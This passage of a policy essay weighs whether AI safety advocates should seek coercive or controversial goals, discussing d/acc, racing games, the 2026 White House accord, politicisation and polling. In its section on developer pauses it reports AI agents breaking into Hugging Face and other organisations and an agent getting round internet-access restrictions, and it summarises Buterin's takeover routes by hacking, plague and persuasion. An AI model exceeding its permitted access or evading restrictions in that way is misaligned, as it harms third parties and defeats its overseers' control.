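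Under Nozick's conditions, whether the accord was coercive depends partly on whether the companies found the threat credible, and they had reason not to. The administration had repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation (Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026). On the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The accord therefore probably belongs with the voluntary standards.

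A more credible threat of legislation might have produced a stronger accord, which counts against premise 4. If companies promise more when they fear a law, someone has to do the political work that makes a law a realistic prospect. An advocate who spent her career negotiating voluntary pledges could still depend on colleagues campaigning for penalties.

### Coercion without controversy, and the reverse

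Coercion depends on the means a goal requires, while controversy depends on who objects, which can change within a year. For example, a law that imprisons people for using AI to make sexual images of children is highly coercive, but no large, organised group opposes it. AI companies would oppose a campaign to persuade their engineers to resign, even though it would coerce nobody.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts another example of controversy without coercion, from the philosopher Colin Bird. If a state funded a religious mission through a voluntary lottery rather than taxes, people whose interests the mission ignored could still reasonably object.

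An advocate who mainly fears a backlash can support a popular law with stiff penalties. One who mainly fears the abuse of state power should be wary of that law however popular it is, but can support a campaign of resignations even if it annoys the industry. Under the argument for staying out of politics, advocates should avoid both coercion and controversy, which rules out more goals than either fear alone would.

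### Why prefer goals that force nobody?

One reason to prefer non-coercive goals is consent. The philosopher Charles Larmore, following Kant, argues that securing obedience simply by threats treats people as objects and ignores their ability to act on reasons. An advocate who shows a developer that its model conceals its aims gives the developer a reason to act. But if the fears about AI are justified, the people in danger haven't consented either. Even John Stuart Mill, who wanted strict limits on what society may force people to do, allowed compulsion to protect others from harm.

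Non-coercive measures are also easier to reverse. A company can quickly abandon a bad voluntary standard, while repealing a bad law requires a majority and ending a bad treaty may require several governments. Rules about AI can also age quickly. SB 1047, a Californian bill of 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out in *d/acc* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained an excellent model for about $6 million. (That figure excludes earlier experiments, but the threshold was clearly vulnerable to falling costs.) Still, some non-coercive acts cannot be undone, such as publishing a discovery or releasing a model that thousands of people then download.

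The strongest reason is probably the danger of giving anyone so much power. An office that can stop a dangerous model can also stop an honest competitor, or a company whose owner has offended the president. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a state can use the same techniques for ordinary law enforcement or forced migration, as its rulers decide. Companies may also capture a regulator and turn it against their rivals. According to Baker Botts, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that corporations could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that work as an anti-competitive "moat".

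The alternative to a powerful regulator may be a powerful company. If one developer could build a system that no government could resist, declining to regulate that developer wouldn't prevent a concentration of power.

### Buterin's defensive programme

Buterin has worked out in some detail a programme for advocates that doesn't rely on central control. He calls it d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". The aim is to speed up technologies that help people protect themselves more than they help anyone attack, and to prefer those that spread power.

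He asks how an AI system could take over the world and proposes a defence against each route. The AI might hack our computers, so engineers should write software they can mathematically prove to be free of certain flaws. It might release a plague, so people should clean indoor air, monitor wastewater for new viruses and publish instructions for making vaccines. It might also persuade us to trust it or distrust one another, so people need tools such as Community Notes, which lets readers attach corrections to misleading posts on social media.

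Buterin illustrates this with a story about a pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices detect the new virus in the air, and most people rely on filters and ventilation. About 60% of people put on a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. This is enough to end the outbreak because the filters have already slowed the virus. If each infected person would have infected two others in filtered air, and 60% of infected people took precautions that worked perfectly, the average would fall to 0.8 and the disease would die out. The story is fictional, and real precautions would be less than perfect, but it shows how a defence can succeed even if 40% of people ignore it.

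He prefers this to slowing technology down because delay has serious downsides, and because in any world that isn't totalitarian, whoever cheats most will get ahead. He concedes that restraint can work for a while, as with nuclear non-proliferation. He distrusts central control because the danger often comes from the centre. He thinks militaries are the most likely to create a disastrous superintelligence, and governments usually exempt their own militaries from safety rules.

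Defensive technology needs funding, and much of it has no obvious business model. Buterin wants to avoid central planning here too, so he has helped design schemes in which many small donors or jurors decide where the money goes. He admits that one of them, quadratic funding, tends to become a popularity contest.

The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that there may not be enough time. Some of his critics expect AI to match people within three years and to reach superintelligence three years after that, and they say the world must also slow the dangerous technologies. In reply, he proposes two coercive measures.

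He would begin with liability. Making users pay for harm would encourage them to choose AI that stays under their control. But few users could pay for a catastrophe, so he would extend liability to the companies that build models and offer them as a service. He also suggests charging the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks to cause a disaster. This would give every hospital and laboratory a reason to secure its machines, though it seems harsh on owners who are themselves victims of the hacking.

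If liability weren't enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. The signatures would work for all the chips or for none, so no government could quietly exempt its army. Shutting down chips this way involves no threat and leaves their owners no choice, so it wouldn't count as coercion under Nozick's definition. This seems a good reason to count direct force as coercion.

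Buterin regards both measures as stopgaps to gain time for the defences, since a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today. So even a writer who strongly prefers decentralised, voluntary means doesn't rely on them alone if superintelligence may come soon. His defences also do little about gradual disempowerment, because it involves no attack. For that he has more speculative hopes, such as building AI as tools and eventually linking it closely to human brains.

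### Two invented races

Buterin's claim that cheats will get ahead is true only if developers want to cheat. Suppose Aster and a rival, Birch, must each decide whether to race towards a more powerful model or restrain themselves until they know how to control it. The table gives Aster's results in two games, and in one of them with a penalty added. Birch's results mirror Aster's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

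| | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 2 for racing | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Aster races, Birch restrains | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Aster restrains, Birch races | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Aster does better by racing whether Birch restrains (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 1). The same is true for Birch, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had restrained. Better information doesn't help them, because Aster would still race even if an infallible inspector confirmed that Birch was restraining.

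Now suppose that a government imposes a penalty of 2 on anyone who races. If Birch restrains, Aster gets 3 by restraining and only 2 by racing. If Birch races, Aster gets 1 by restraining and 0 by racing. Restraint is now Aster's best choice whatever Birch does. Any penalty above 1 is enough if the government catches everyone who races. If it catches only half of them, the average penalty is only 1, and racing is as good as restraint. Coercive law therefore needs reliable ways to detect violations, and technical researchers are most likely to invent them.

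With the penalty in place, both companies show restraint, neither is penalized, and each gets 3 instead of 2. Each could therefore sensibly ask the government to coerce it along with its rival. Hobbes defended the state in much the same way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that whoever keeps an agreement first has no assurance that the other side will keep it too, unless there is a power that can punish.

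Companies can sometimes do the punishing themselves. If Aster and Birch expect to make the same choice many times, each can hold back until the other races, then race in every later round. The company that races first gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each later round, so restraint is worthwhile if the chance of another round is always at least one half. But if the first company to build superintelligence wins everything or destroys everything, there may be no later round in which to punish it.

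The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. Here Aster prefers restraint if Birch restrains (4 instead of 3), perhaps because it fears losing control of its own model, but prefers racing if Birch races (2 instead of 1). If *p* is the probability that Birch restrains, Aster can expect 4*p* + (1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing, so it should restrain if *p* is more than one half. Trustworthy information can be enough to bring about restraint without any threats. Without such information, both may race simply because each expects the other to. A legal penalty could also reassure them. John Rawls thought that public penalties remove people's grounds for suspecting that others are breaking the rules, and that they may never have to be imposed.

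Information is less likely to produce restraint when there are more companies. Suppose Aster has five rivals, and restraint pays off only if all five restrain. If they decide independently, Aster has to be about 87% sure of each one to be 50% sure of them all. If even one rival has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, an honest inspector will report that it is racing, and the others will race too. Premise 4 is therefore most plausible if every leading developer is in a stag hunt. If one of them is not, the others would need a law that binds it.

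### What developers have done voluntarily

Executives often say they would slow down if their rivals did. This doesn't show which game they are in, because both companies prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing in either game. A company's behavior once it was confident that its rivals had stopped would be better evidence.

Anthropic's policy on pausing development is indirect evidence about whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. The company used to promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A company that restrains itself alone gets the worst result in both games, so either would explain the change. The exception for a company with a clear lead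 hints at a stag hunt, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would use its lead rather than pause. But the exception is only a statement of intent, and Anthropic had just withdrawn a stronger one.

Later that year, companies did pause some training. In July many AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI found that the agents were probably its own. It suspended part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its account in *Path to Astra*. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during tests, suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got round restrictions on its internet access. The Associated Press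 reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* that the company would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

Neither game predicts these pauses, because in both of them a company that stops while its rival continues gets a payoff of only 1. The most likely explanation is that the games leave out some consequences of continuing. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits, angry customers and official investigations, so for a few weeks stopping can be better than carrying on even if nobody else stops. The companies also made their decisions under some coercion. Laws against hacking and deception already existed, and Baker Botts reports that the FTC opened an investigation into several AI companies. The pauses are good evidence that developers will hold back after an accident of their own,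 but much weaker evidence that they would hold back for years to prevent somebody else's accident or one that hasn't happened yet.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whether or not others did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Companies in a stag hunt would do roughly this, since a company that intends to restrain itself wants its rivals to know. But a company that intends to race also gives up little by admitting evaluators, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a refusal would have been. Within days Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied that the industry had no need to slow down, as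 ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Coordination may also require a government's help because competitors who agree to hold back their products can break antitrust law.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. In June, the president had already set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine the most advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Under the accord, each company is also to have four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, that President Trump called it "morally binding", and that it doesn't appear to cover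 the wider industry.

The four layers don't commit a company to slowing down, and they don't quite supply the information that a stag hunt requires. The audit reports go to the company's own board and cover whether its controls work, so Aster would learn whether its own monitoring was sound, but not whether Birch was racing. If the companies published the audits, and the auditors also reported the size and timing of training runs, the accord could do much more to reassure rivals without any penalties.

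CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met representatives of the six signatories on 3 December and set dates. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a process for putting their controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date. A company that misses these dates will have broken its word to the White House, but the accord provides no penalty.

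## How political campaigning provokes opposition

If advocates want companies to face a penalty for missing dates like these, they will have to campaign for a law. According to Premise 2, such a campaign would provoke opposition, and the resulting law might be bad or open to abuse. People could oppose the campaign because it makes a technical question partisan, or because they distrust anyone who seems to want power.

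### How an issue leaves the specialists

Some advocates who fear politicisation rely on a model that the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed from American cases. The model starts from politicians' limited attention, as Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues explain in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006). Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at a time, so they leave thousands of others to small communities of officials, companies and experts, who work on them out of public view.

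In the model, a single interest that dominates one of these communities has a policy monopoly. The monopoly depends on a widely accepted image of the subject, which mixes facts with emotional appeal. Civilian nuclear power, for example, once stood for economic progress under expert management. As long as outsiders accept the image, they leave the subject alone and policy changes slowly.

Change comes when opponents spread a different image. Once they associated nuclear power with danger and environmental damage, people who had stayed away felt entitled to intervene, and the monopoly began to collapse. A small event can then have large effects, because press coverage, public worry and congressional hearings each increase the others. In the late 1960s all three rose together over crime. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms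 between 1969 and 1972. The new institutions usually remain after public attention moves on.

The model describes how an issue reaches Congress and the president, but not why the parties then take opposite sides. The National Rifle Association's 1977 convention did much to divide the parties over gun control. After it, the association turned from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Even so, a politicised issue can include measures that few people dispute. Most supporters of both parties, for example, still want to keep guns from people under domestic violence restraining orders.

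The model supports the fear in premise 2 that the people who understand an issue can lose control of it, but it also implies that major policy changes rarely happen until that happens. An advocate who wants a research grant therefore loses little by keeping the subject among specialists, while one who wants an international treaty may lose her only chance of getting it. Drawing wider attention is also a risk for her, because it could lead to a law that speeds AI up.

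A reader who later reviewed *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* thought this dilemma was unavoidable in the United States. He argued that Americans are so thoroughly sorted into two camps that any prominent issue will divide them unless the electoral system changes. If he is right, advocates have to choose how much agreement to give up to gain the prominence needed to pass a law.

### Did Biden's order turn Republicans against AI safety?

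In early 2023, AI safety was still a specialist concern. Leicht recalls in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* that politicians were aware they knew little about AI, so they wanted experts to explain it and accepted the experts' warnings too. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met prominent safety advocates several times before his government founded its safety institute and held its summit.

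In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. An executive order instructs government agencies and needs no vote in Congress. Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government, although they could still release a model that had done badly. The Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Donald Trump revoked it on the day he took office in January 2025.

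Some advocates believe the order itself created lasting Republican opposition to a cause that had been fairly neutral. They had taken technocratic proposals to whichever administration was in power, and its approval was enough to put the other party off. Leicht thinks that once a politician recognises a proposal as what the other side wanted last year, no clever reframing will make it acceptable. He adds that Republicans associated AI safety with Democrats closely enough to punish it, but Democrats didn't care enough to campaign on it.

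Others think the order revealed existing hostility, partly to regulation in general and partly to anything Biden had done. A lobbyist who dealt with Republican congressional staff in 2025 found them open to reducing catastrophic risks but unwilling to commit before they knew the new administration's position. He still thought the order was a mistake, because it reduced the risk only slightly and no Republican had endorsed it. He would have insisted on sponsors from both parties. A defender of the order replied that Congress had seemed unlikely to act in time, and that companies required to report bad test results have good reason to avoid them.

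In 2026 Anthropic showed senior White House officials its Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is remarkably good at finding weaknesses in software. News Times' *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026) reports that this changed the administration's attitude. On 2 June Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most advanced models for 30 days before release. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the White House contrasted this with Biden's approach, which it considered top-down, and said it was working "hand-in-hand" with industry. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the order expressly says it is not intended to create compulsory licensing.

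A Republican president asked for testing before release less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's order, which would be surprising if Republicans had opposed such testing mainly because Biden supported it. Their opposition to testing itself was evidently weak. They seem more strongly opposed to compulsory testing, but Republicans disliked regulating business long before Biden, so his order can't be the main cause. The order probably did some damage, since the administration took such trouble to distance itself from it, but the damage seems to have been only a delay.

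Elected Republicans also disagree with one another about AI rules. According to Politico's *Poll* (2026), Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida opposed Trump's efforts to override state AI laws and tried unsuccessfully to pass an AI "bill of rights", while the administration told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill. Opposing AI rules is unlikely to have become part of Republican identity, since the party's own governors and legislators are proposing them.

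Leicht has a different explanation for the attacks on safety advocates by technology investors allied with Trump, particularly David Sacks, who was the White House's adviser on AI. Safety advocates were less risky to attack than populists who want to protect jobs from technology. Powerful Republicans share the populists' worries, so attacking the populists would start a fight within the party, whereas there were no "AI safety senators" to offend when Leicht was writing. This would explain why Sacks attacked safety advocates even though they mostly like technology. It also suggests that lacking allies in a party can provoke as much hostility as campaigning does, which is a reason for more political work among Republicans.

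### Why outsiders suspect a grab for power

Even a campaign with supporters in both parties may arouse suspicion. Ngo's *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, written in 2024 while he worked at OpenAI, explains why. He observes that AI safety advocates raise a great deal of money, seek influence in governments and companies, try to shape AI systems' values, prefer to hire people who share their worries, recruit students (including some still at school), and try to keep certain research and models from becoming public. These are all forms of what he calls structural power-seeking.

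Every group that wants to achieve something does this to some extent. Ngo thinks safety advocates do it more than most because they reason from the outcomes they want, and power is obviously useful for achieving those, and because they fear that the rest of the world will act too late. They have also focused on winning over a small elite with similar motives.

Outsiders can't tell whether a noble reason for gaining power is sincere or an excuse, so they resist. Newspapers print stories that make AI safety sound like a conspiracy, critics attack billionaires for funding it, and scholars of AI ethics ask whose values the advocates want to give AI. Ngo expects the resistance to get worse because, as more people realise that control over AI is worth having, those who are best at winning power struggles will compete for it, making it harder for safety advocates to win.

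Advocates can't reassure people just by stating good intentions, because insincere advocates would say the same things. Suppose an official thinks there is an 80% chance that an advocate is sincere. If the advocate says she only wants to prevent a catastrophe, his estimate should stay at 80%. Now suppose she promises never to work for the agency she wants the government to create. If 90% of sincere advocates would make that promise but only 30% of insincere ones would, he should raise his estimate to about 92%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders learn most from acts that a power-seeker would be reluctant to take.

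To build legitimacy, Ngo similarly recommends informing the public and designing ways to stop power from becoming too concentrated, since people are much less likely to mistake either for a power grab. He also recommends prioritizing competence, because he expects AI's dangers to become obvious to more people as it improves. Whether today's decision-makers already worry about AI therefore matters less to him than whether they can respond sensibly to a confusing emergency. He later warned that advocates who think it is their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will want to control everyone who might spoil the plan. In his view, their attempts will backfire, and the failures will persuade them that they need even more control.

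Several readers objected that Ngo's own employer was seeking more power than any advocacy group, and that some of what he called power-seeking was really an attempt to stop others from seeking power. Ngo added a disclosure and a note, and agreed that big AI companies seek power too. He said this is a large part of why the public distrusts them, but he thought most people already took their power-seeking into account.

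His reply is reasonable about the advocates' reputation, because people can distrust both a company and its critics. But the objection matters for how advocates should respond to the distrust, because if they give up influence to look less threatening, the companies will keep theirs. A general law also differs from most of the items on Ngo's list. A treaty on AI chips, for example, would move power from companies to governments, and the people who campaigned for it would gain little unless they went on to run the inspectorate. Ngo's argument is therefore more persuasive against placing allies in important jobs than against campaigning openly for rules that bind everyone.

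Ngo does not think advocates should always avoid criticism, either. He says people can easily overrate the harm from bad publicity, and that avoiding it often does more harm than the publicity would.

### Leicht's case against a movement

Leicht argues that a popular movement would make things worse rather than solve Ngo's problem, even though millions of supporters give a cause more legitimacy than a few donors can. He published his argument in 2025, two weeks before Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for the general public.

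Leicht expects that few people will march because of a complicated argument about losing control of AI, so organisers will have to appeal to existing worries about jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. These supporters will then commit to a few simple demands and judge the movement by whether it achieves them.

That is a problem because safety advocates often need to change their demands. A movement founded to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have had an unworkable demand by 2025. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can observe whether an AI policy has prevented extinction. Without such evidence to justify a change, the movement may keep an outdated demand or drift towards a more popular cause. Politicians can also satisfy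 a vague demand for "AI regulation" with a law that does nothing about the worst risks.

He also worries that paid organising will make public opposition look inauthentic. He attributes the defeat of the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove, largely to public opposition that politicians believed was genuine. A senator cares about 5,000 activists mainly because they may represent many more voters who feel the same way. A senator who discovers that a foundation paid to organise them learns much less about those voters, and may also begin to doubt the ones who weren't organised.

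Research on environmental protest suggests that radicals can help moderates if the public can tell them apart. Leicht doubts that the public could tell AI safety protesters from policy experts, since many in both groups would have the same funders. Opponents would blame the whole field whenever a protester did something foolish.

Transformer describes an incident that illustrates this fear. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, hired John Sherman, a former television producer, as its director of public engagement. It parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to walk to the laboratories and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the wording. The Center could limit the damage because he worked for it, but a loose movement can't dismiss its members.

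Leicht instead proposes a variety of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake in AI. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress by campaigning for laws against AI-generated sexual images of children. Artists could organise over copyright, and workers over automation. A narrow group has less scope to stray from its original goal, and its mistakes are less likely to discredit safety experts.

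But narrow groups can also seem inauthentic. If the same few foundations fund the young people, the artists and the workers, a hostile official could call them a single campaign in disguise, which may sound worse than an open movement. These groups would also struggle to ask for anything as ambitious as a treaty, since a copyright dispute, for example, doesn't require one. Leicht's advice is much more helpful to someone who wants modest rules and expects expert influence to produce them than to someone who thinks only an international ban would be enough.

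### What happens if advocates avoid the public

Transformer responds to the case against a movement by arguing that the public has become angry about AI anyway. It cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI even less favourably, on balance, than the immigration enforcement agency ICE. It also argues that safety advocates left a vacuum by working in private, and that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and violent individuals are now filling it.

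The claim about lobbyists is the weakest. The industry had strong reasons to spend money on politics whether or not safety advocates talked to the public, and it might have spent more against a larger movement. The claim about populists is more convincing. Opponents of data centres and critics of billionaires have reached many people who have never heard of alignment, and a poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. If legislators respond to the worries they hear about most, they may well pass laws that ignore the risk of extinction.

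Transformer discusses the petrol bomb attack on Sam Altman's house in April 2026. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack that listed the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written about the risk of extinction from AI. Many people online expressed delight at the attack, often under their own names. Transformer suggests the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear into political action.

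This is hard to establish from one case, and some of its details count against it. The suspect had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years in the online forum of PauseAI, a campaign group that condemned the attack. So he already had a peaceful outlet, although a chat forum gives people much less to do than a campaign with meetings and candidates. Transformer's comparison with climate change is better evidence. Scientists and activists have warned of a climate catastrophe for decades, and oil executives haven't faced a matching rise in attacks. That suggests frightening messages needn't lead to violence, at least when a large movement spreads them.

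McCoy of Humans First wants safety advocates to join campaigns over jobs, surveillance and children, issues he sees as symptoms of a few unaccountable companies having too much power. But their allies in these campaigns may have different goals. A union may be satisfied with compensation for lost jobs, and residents who defeat a data centre may not mind if the company builds it elsewhere. Neither outcome would slow AI development much. Some advocates of an international pause therefore prefer to spend their time explaining superintelligence, because they think such a radical measure is realistic only if politicians understand why it might be necessary.

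Leicht admitted to Transformer that he has no solution to the huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else. Neither side has shown that its approach would work. But Transformer makes it hard to see silence as the safe option, because the public debate continues without the advocates.

### Did the warnings start the race?

Leicht fears that a campaign would fail to persuade people of the right things, while Landau-Taylor fears that it might inspire people to build superintelligence. He says that in 2013 he asked two leading rationalists, including the head of MIRI at the time, whether publicity about superintelligence might have this effect. By his account, both found that entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits of publicity would outweigh the risk. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) also alleged that those who warn of extinction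 were doing their best to accelerate AI.

The warnings very likely influenced who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, given the connections he describes among the companies and their early supporters. He adds that from 2015 to 2022 leading effective altruists invited the companies to recruit at their conferences, which gave the companies talent as well as money.

It is much less clear that powerful AI would have come many years later without the warnings. Neural networks were winning image-recognition contests by 2012. Google had its own AI research group before it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, in 2017. None of this depended on fears of extinction, and companies would have wanted better translation, search and advertising anyway. But OpenAI bet on making transformers very large before Google did, so without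 OpenAI the race might have started somewhat later. The warnings probably changed who led the race and may have brought it forward, but nobody has shown by how much.

Landau-Taylor expects Washington to react to the warnings as the founders did, by building AI, this time for the military. So far it hasn't. When Mythos alarmed the White House, the government first responded with mild caution, asking to inspect models before release. The order also requires security agencies to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). The prediction could still come true if officials learn from these tests that a model is very good at hacking and decide they want one for themselves.

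Warnings about AI also reveal less than they used to. In 2013 an investor might have first learned from an AI safety advocate that superintelligence was possible. By 2026 AI companies were announcing their ambitions publicly. Another essay or petition is very unlikely to alert the Pentagon to something it has overlooked, so the episode with the laboratories is a poor guide to what public campaigning would do now.

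Landau-Taylor also argues against slowing AI down because American institutions are getting worse and will handle the technology less competently if it arrives later. One reply is that dangerous AI will probably cause damage short of extinction first, and slower development leaves more time to learn from that damage. Most advocates also want the extra time for technical research, which accumulates even while governments decline.

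### Rules that cost an industry money

Many goals are popular with voters in both parties, and advocates might hope to avoid this opposition by choosing those. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation gave 1,202 Americans briefings and arguments on both sides before asking about specific policies, and published the results in *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* describes a similar survey of 1,007 likely voters, and the Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* describes another by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group.

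| Policy | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before use, for AI that makes important decisions about people | 84% | 81% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Government audits of such AI, with a duty to fix problems | 82% | 78% | Program for Public Consultation |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | 72% | 72% | Tech.co |
| Formal government review before wide release of the most advanced models | 64% | 76% | Fort Worth Star-Telegram |
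| No building of AI until it is controllable | 83% | 84% | Tech.co |
| A treaty banning weapons that kill without human control, with an agency to enforce it | 75% | 77% | Program for Public Consultation |

Several of these goals are coercive, and one resembles a moratorium, yet a majority of each party supports every measure, and the largest gap between the parties is 12 points. In a Vanderbilt University poll of March 2026, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to support regulating AI (61% to 56%), according to Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026). Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 80% of Americans wanted the federal government to be able to block a risky system. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an international survey, also found broad support for putting safety before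 innovation, though support was weaker in China and India.

The polls have limits. Advocacy groups paid for some of them, and few questions mention what a policy would cost. Many people haven't thought much about the subject. In Verasight's poll, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with a dispute over the safety of an Anthropic model to say whether they trusted the company or the government more. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that the parties' views on regulation differ, so they may disagree more about regulation in general than about particular rules. Above all, as Leicht points out, hardly any voters name AI safety when pollsters ask which issues matter most to them, so a politician can ignore it without losing many votes.

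The Program for Public Consultation's poll is the most informative because respondents heard the objections first. Majorities of 59 to 69% found the arguments against government testing convincing, including that caution would hurt innovation. Respondents still supported testing. But the briefings were short, and a rich industry can repeat its objections for months.

But popular support doesn't make a goal uncontroversial in premise 4's sense, because a large, organised group can still oppose it. Suppose a safety rule would cost five companies $200 million each and benefit each of 100 million people by $20. The total benefit would be $2 billion and the total cost $1 billion. Yet each company has good reason to spend millions to defeat the rule, while hardly anybody will write to a senator about $20. Economists have used similar reasoning since the 1960s to explain why small groups with a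 lot at stake often beat large ones.

Trump's June order fits this pattern. In May, a poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation found that 71% of Republican voters preferred mandatory testing of AI models and 17% preferred voluntary testing, according to The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). Trump was due to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, as Mitchell (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The earlier version gave the government up to 90 days to review a model, and the final version reduced this to 30, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Axios reports that some of those involved wanted mandatory review and that Sacks helped keep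 it voluntary.

So even a scheme that companies were free to refuse met resistance when it threatened to delay their products by three months. Leicht expects such resistance. Politicians of both parties sometimes pass sensible measures while nobody is paying attention, but he thinks this works only for policies that impose little burden, because somebody will publicize a burdensome one and make it partisan.

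Some rules that cost an industry money face no organised opposition. This may be because the cost is small, because the largest companies welcome a rule that hurts their smaller rivals more, or because opposing the rule would be too embarrassing, as with rules against sexual images of children. None of these reasons is likely to apply to rules that would seriously slow the leading AI companies. If advocates abandon every goal that a large group opposes, they will in effect let the industry decide which laws they can ask for.

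### Politics that the cause requires

Even if some opposition is unavoidable, advocates can avoid adding to it by staying out of unrelated causes. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who discovers that an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She testifies before Congress and founds an institute to deflect the asteroid, but she also posts her opinions on zoning reform. She may be right about zoning, but people will begin to wonder whether she really believes the asteroid is a danger.

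The essay calls the politics that a cause can't do without "load-bearing". For AI safety, this includes licensing, treaties and controls on computing power. The essay calls the rest "hobby politics", such as an AI researcher's opinions on immigration, feminism, the Middle East or housing in San Francisco. Each of these opinions annoys some people who might otherwise have listened. This harms everyone in the field, because outsiders don't distinguish carefully between safety advocates.

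It recommends three rules. Safety organisations should endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI, and take no official positions on other subjects. The more public an individual's role, the less they should say about their other causes, which is close to Winga's advice to experts. And advocates should look for champions on both the left and the right, because even a message that should appeal to everyone won't stop the parties from dividing over it.

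The essay draws that last lesson from climate change. Saving the planet for our children is about as universal as a message can be, but carbon taxes and limits on drilling threatened powerful industries, which spent decades presenting climate policy as a left-wing pet cause. Activists then made this easier by taking up many other left-wing causes. If the essay is right about the industries, however, avoiding other subjects could have helped only so much, because oil companies would have fought a carbon tax anyway. The rules are still worth following, since an AI researcher loses very little by saying nothing about immigration.

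One critic of the essay thought trying to please both parties had been a mistake from the start. He wished people worried about AI had joined the left, which he thought would have made them warier of commercial motives and less willing to work for AI companies. The author replied that much of the left regards AI as a scam, whereas safety advocates fear it because it works, and that Republicans such as DeSantis and Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn are seriously worried about it too.

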